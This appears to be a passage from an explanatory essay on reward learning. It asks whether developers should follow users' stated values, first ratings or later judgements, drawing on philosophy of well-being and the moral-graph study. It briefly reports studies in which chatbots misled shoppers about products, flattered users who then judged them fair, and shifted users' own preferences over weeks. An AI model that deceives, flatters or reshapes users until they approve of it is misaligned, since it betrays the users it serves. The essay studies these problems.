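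No published study seems to test whether questionnaire answers or first ratings better predict what people endorse later. The indirect evidence from existing studies doesn't clearly favour either method.

The shopping experiment suggests how a questionnaire could help. Requirements such as 8K resolution were fixed before the conversation, and the chatbot could not change them, only mislead people about whether a product met them. A developer who knew the requirements and the facts about the products could have predicted many of the disappointments that the first ratings missed. But a questionnaire about values would not supply those facts. The researchers also assigned the requirements, so the experiment doesn't show that people know their own.

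Stating a preference in advance might not have protected participants in the flattery experiments. They called the flattering chatbot objective and fair about as often as the critical one. If someone says in a questionnaire that they want honest advice, and then believes a flattering chatbot is giving it, their stated preference and their first rating will both favour that chatbot. A separate check for flattery might catch the problem if it doesn't rely on the user's impression.

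The four-week trial raises a different difficulty, because using the AI changed how participants answered a general question about how likely they were to seek AI companionship. By the end, the groups with relationship-seeking AI gave higher answers than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial answers. An initial questionnaire would therefore have described what people wanted less accurately by the end of the trial, but whether they were happy to have changed is a separate question.

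*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) includes some of what a direct comparison would need. Participants filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, chose among three advisors' replies to each of eight dilemmas, and then picked advisors for new tasks. This could show whether stated values or earlier choices better predict which advisors people pick next. But people pick an advisor for a new task before seeing what the advice leads to, so that choice is also a forecast. PRISM-X participants returned after almost two years to review what they had written and rate new responses, but they did not judge how the old responses had worked out.

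## Which judgement should count when they conflict?

A developer who could perfectly predict what people will endorse later would still have to decide whether to reward it. The user who asked for blunt criticism, preferred the flattering review and then regretted it has made three judgements, and the developer needs a reason to follow one of them. Philosophers have argued about such reasons for decades, mostly in debates about well-being, where they ask which of people's wants count if what is good for people depends on what they want.

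### What people want to want

The preferences about preferences that Hirschman described resemble what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had called second-order desires in 1971. A person who also wants a particular desire to move them to act has a second-order volition. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his best-known example, in which two addicts each want to take a drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire prevails. If both take the drug, only the unwilling addict has acted against the desire she wanted to follow.

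The user with the grant application may be in a similar position. If they enjoy praise but want their wish for accurate criticism to prevail, their high rating for the flattering review reflects a desire they would rather not act on. On this view, the developer should reward the blunt review, and can do so without claiming to know better than the user, because the user rejects the rating themselves.

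An ordinary questionnaire doesn't establish someone's second-order volitions. Someone who rates blunt criticism as very important may only be guessing what they will like. A better question would be "If you give a flattering review a high rating, should the system write more like it?" A developer could ask this straight after the rating, with both the blunt and the flattering review on the screen, so giving priority to second-order volitions doesn't require favouring answers collected in advance.

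It is also unclear why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. A user might want to enjoy harsh reviews only because their colleagues claim to. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that a theory which derives reasons from desires alone has no basis for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is strongest. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles deal with conflicts among higher-order desires, and with the question of which ones a person identifies with wholeheartedly. A developer can't tell from a slider setting which desires a user identifies with in this way.

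### What people choose

The case for following choices is that the person choosing has read the actual text and knows things that no general statement contains, such as how much criticism they can take today. Following choices also restrains developers, since a company that may overrule users by appealing to their better selves could justify almost any product. On this view, the flattering review wins by five points to three.

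But people can choose something that does them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what would benefit them, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tried it. Like the woman, the user chose without knowing a relevant fact, picking the flattering review when the budget was wrong.

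There is also a technical difficulty, because choices reveal preferences only if we assume something about how well people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from option c, and β is how reliably they choose the option with the highest expected value. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose that option when β is very large. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula.

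Choices show only β multiplied by the gap in value. If 75% of users pick the flattering review, then β = 1 and a gap of 1.10 in its favour fit the data. So do β = −1 and a gap of 1.10 in favour of the blunt review, which would mean that users tend to choose the option they value less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such readings. Nobody thinks people generally choose what they value less, but the dispute here is whether praise leads them to do so, and more choices of the same kind can't settle it.

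### What people would want with full information

Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) proposed that a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and could vividly imagine each option. In Railton's version, as stated in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. The grant example shows why Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual person. A fully informed version of the user would already know about the budget error and have no use for a review, but could still have a view about which review the actual user should get.

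That view would usually favour the accurate review. But the informed self would also know how the user reacts to harshness, and might prefer the same criticism in kinder words if blunt wording would make the user abandon a good proposal. The best output could then be one the user has not seen.

David Enoch objects that people who think desires make things good have no reason to correct those desires. We change a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to track the time. If its reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing as it is. The user, for example, wanted an enthusiastic review of a sound application but got one of an unsound application. Sobel compares the correction to a careful ice cream tasting, where the organisers cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the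 flavours. They can see that these steps help without knowing anyone's favourite in advance.

Sobel's reply is also a good defence of hindsight feedback. But learning one missing fact is far from having full information, and several philosophers doubt that full information is possible.

### Could anyone compare all the alternatives?

Sobel himself argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the approach was unworkable. If the informed self learns what each possible life is like by living them one after another, earlier experiences change later ones. Someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a particular first kiss would have been like, and someone who has read twenty harsh reviews can't read another as a beginner would.

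Suppose instead that the informed self forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. It then has a judgement formed in each life and no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

The forum post *Against utilitarianism* sets out this argument step by step and collects replies. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties, and thought the resulting ranking could be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argued that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of whoever lives it. A commenter on the post accepted that the informed versions of a person might disagree, and concluded that some lives have no ranking.

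Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. One is that people may not care what their informed selves want. The informed self needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt a person's friends. If the actual person lacks empathy, the informed self's advice may not matter to them, just as an imaginary chocolate lover's choice of chocolate pie gives someone who hates chocolate no reason to order one.

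Rosati's other objection is that the informed self may be impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity does. Fully appreciating each life requires being a different kind of person. An informed self that could become both would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

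Norlin replies that these objections apply only to theories that require complete knowledge. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if they knew everything they can know. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates them, so their informed self can consider what kind of person they hope to become. By 2009, Sobel thought informed-desire theories were still the most plausible account of well-being available, although he didn't claim to have answered every objection.

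For a developer comparing two reviews, the weaker standard is probably enough. Shemmer argues that an informed self could reasonably want for us only what it could reliably explain to us, and a developer can tell a user that the budget doesn't add up. Researchers can also check whether the order of the reviews affects the verdict. Rosati's objection is more serious for AI systems that people use for years, because such systems might change their users' characters.

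### Wants that adapt and standards that change

*Sour Grapes* (Jon Elster, 1983) describes how people adapt their wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An applicant who has only ever received empty praise from AI systems may stop wanting detailed criticism. They would express satisfaction in a questionnaire, in their ratings and again a year later. Agreement between all three judgements therefore doesn't prove that people are getting what is good for them.

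Not every adjustment is a mistake. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person noticing from deliberately giving up an unattainable goal. He also suggested that learning tends to last, while adaptation reverses when circumstances do. Suppose the applicant gets detailed reviews for a year, comes to value them, and then loses access. They have probably learned something if they miss the reviews, but if they go back to being content with praise, their wants were probably following what was available.

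A defender of full information can reply that the informed self would know that better reviews exist. This helps if the applicant was merely unaware of them, but not if they know all about detailed reviews and have lost the desire for them through habit.

L. A. Paul raises a different problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also change their core preferences. Her main example is having a child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, she argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like for them.

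The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives people some idea of parenthood. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can build up to imagining parenthood from easier cases, such as babysitting. Paul answers Harman that becoming a parent would not be transformative for someone whose earlier experience was similar enough.

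1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes another response, which is to ask people who have had the experience and know you well. Sarah Moss shows why reports from other people may not be enough. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they will have an epidural can't simply assume they have a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. With parenthood in general, people may not even know which differences between themselves and other parents matter.

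Years with an AI companion might transform a person by changing what they value in friendship, while a single grant review would not. The person might reject that life beforehand and endorse it afterwards, without making a factual mistake either time. A developer who always follows the later judgement risks rewarding an AI system for changing people until they approve of it.

### The moral graph

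Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to collect judgements about such changes directly, without an imaginary informed self. They define a value as the set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out those that matter only as a means. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend checks that it is open for practical reasons, but looks for a place that allows an intimate conversation because they care about that. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other concerns.

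They tested the method on 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes:

1. Pick a question to ChatGPT. Participants chose between a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. State a value. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should take into account when answering. If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot could ask for a personal story or a role model. It then wrote a "values card" listing what to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.
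3. Judge changes. Participants read three stories, also by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another. For each, they said whether the person had become wiser.
4. Build the graph. If most voters saw a gain in wisdom and few disagreed about the direction, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In the parenting case, for example, participants thought it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to inspire discipline.

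Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the best value for a context. A value scores higher when arrows lead to it from values that score high. Suppose the context is giving feedback on someone's work. Arrows lead from "protect their confidence" and "praise their effort" to "say what is wrong", and another leads from there to "show how to fix it". With PageRank's usual settings, the first two values score 0.13 each, "say what is wrong" scores 0.34 and "show how to fix it" scores 0.41. The last value scores highest even though only one arrow leads to it, because that arrow comes from a high-scoring value. The method assumes that gains in wisdom add up along a chain, which the researchers have checked for only one step.

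A developer could then look up the top value for a user's situation and reward responses that fit its card. In this invented graph, the developer would reward a review that points out the budget error and explains how to correct it, even if the user would have rated pure praise higher.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value's place on the graph was fair after seeing which neighbouring values others had judged wiser and less wise. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, says that disagreement about direction eliminated only two of 71 possible arrows.

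The researchers also found some evidence that the graph reflects relevant experience. Among women who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". This value rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added more participants' votes, but fell slightly when they counted only direct votes. The evidence covers only one value on one question.

Participants may have agreed on the arrows partly because the researchers had GPT-4 write stories that made each change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If those participants also see a gain in wisdom, the votes mainly measure how persuasive the stories are.

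Voters also hadn't necessarily gone through the changes they judged. By the researchers' definition, a value proves wiser once a person has learned to choose by it, but participants only read about a fictional character who had. Someone without children can approve of igniting a child's curiosity without having tried it, so their vote is a forecast, like a first rating. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations, which would at least describe changes that somebody went through. Participants hadn't used a model trained on the graph either, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once such graphs have real consequences.

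### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a reward model that learns only the preference loses the reasons. Some values may also have no common scale. A user may be unable to say how much encouragement would make up for a missed error, but the reward model has to produce a number anyway. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so a user may have no single preference to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider learned rewards suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one consideration against another.

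They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in those roles. For a system that reviews grant applications, applicants and funders might agree that a reviewer must check the budget and not invent faults. A review that left out the budget error would then fail, however much the user enjoyed it, although the user could still choose the tone. Frankfurt's view supports the same result if the user disowns their taste for praise, and so does the full-information view as long as the criticism doesn't make them give up. Only the view that puts choices first favours the review that left out the budget error.

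Developers could still collect ratings and comparisons under this proposal, but they would ask labellers which review better does what a competent reviewer should do, not which one they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for treating answers to these two questions as if they were the same.

Their paper proposes a research agenda and leaves the question open. One difficulty is that an agreed standard can suit most people and still fail someone who needs much blunter criticism than average. Another is that developers have to get the standards from people too. Applicants and funders may all agree that a reviewer should be frank, then disagree once they read a frank review, so a developer would still have to decide whether to show them outputs before asking what the standards should be.
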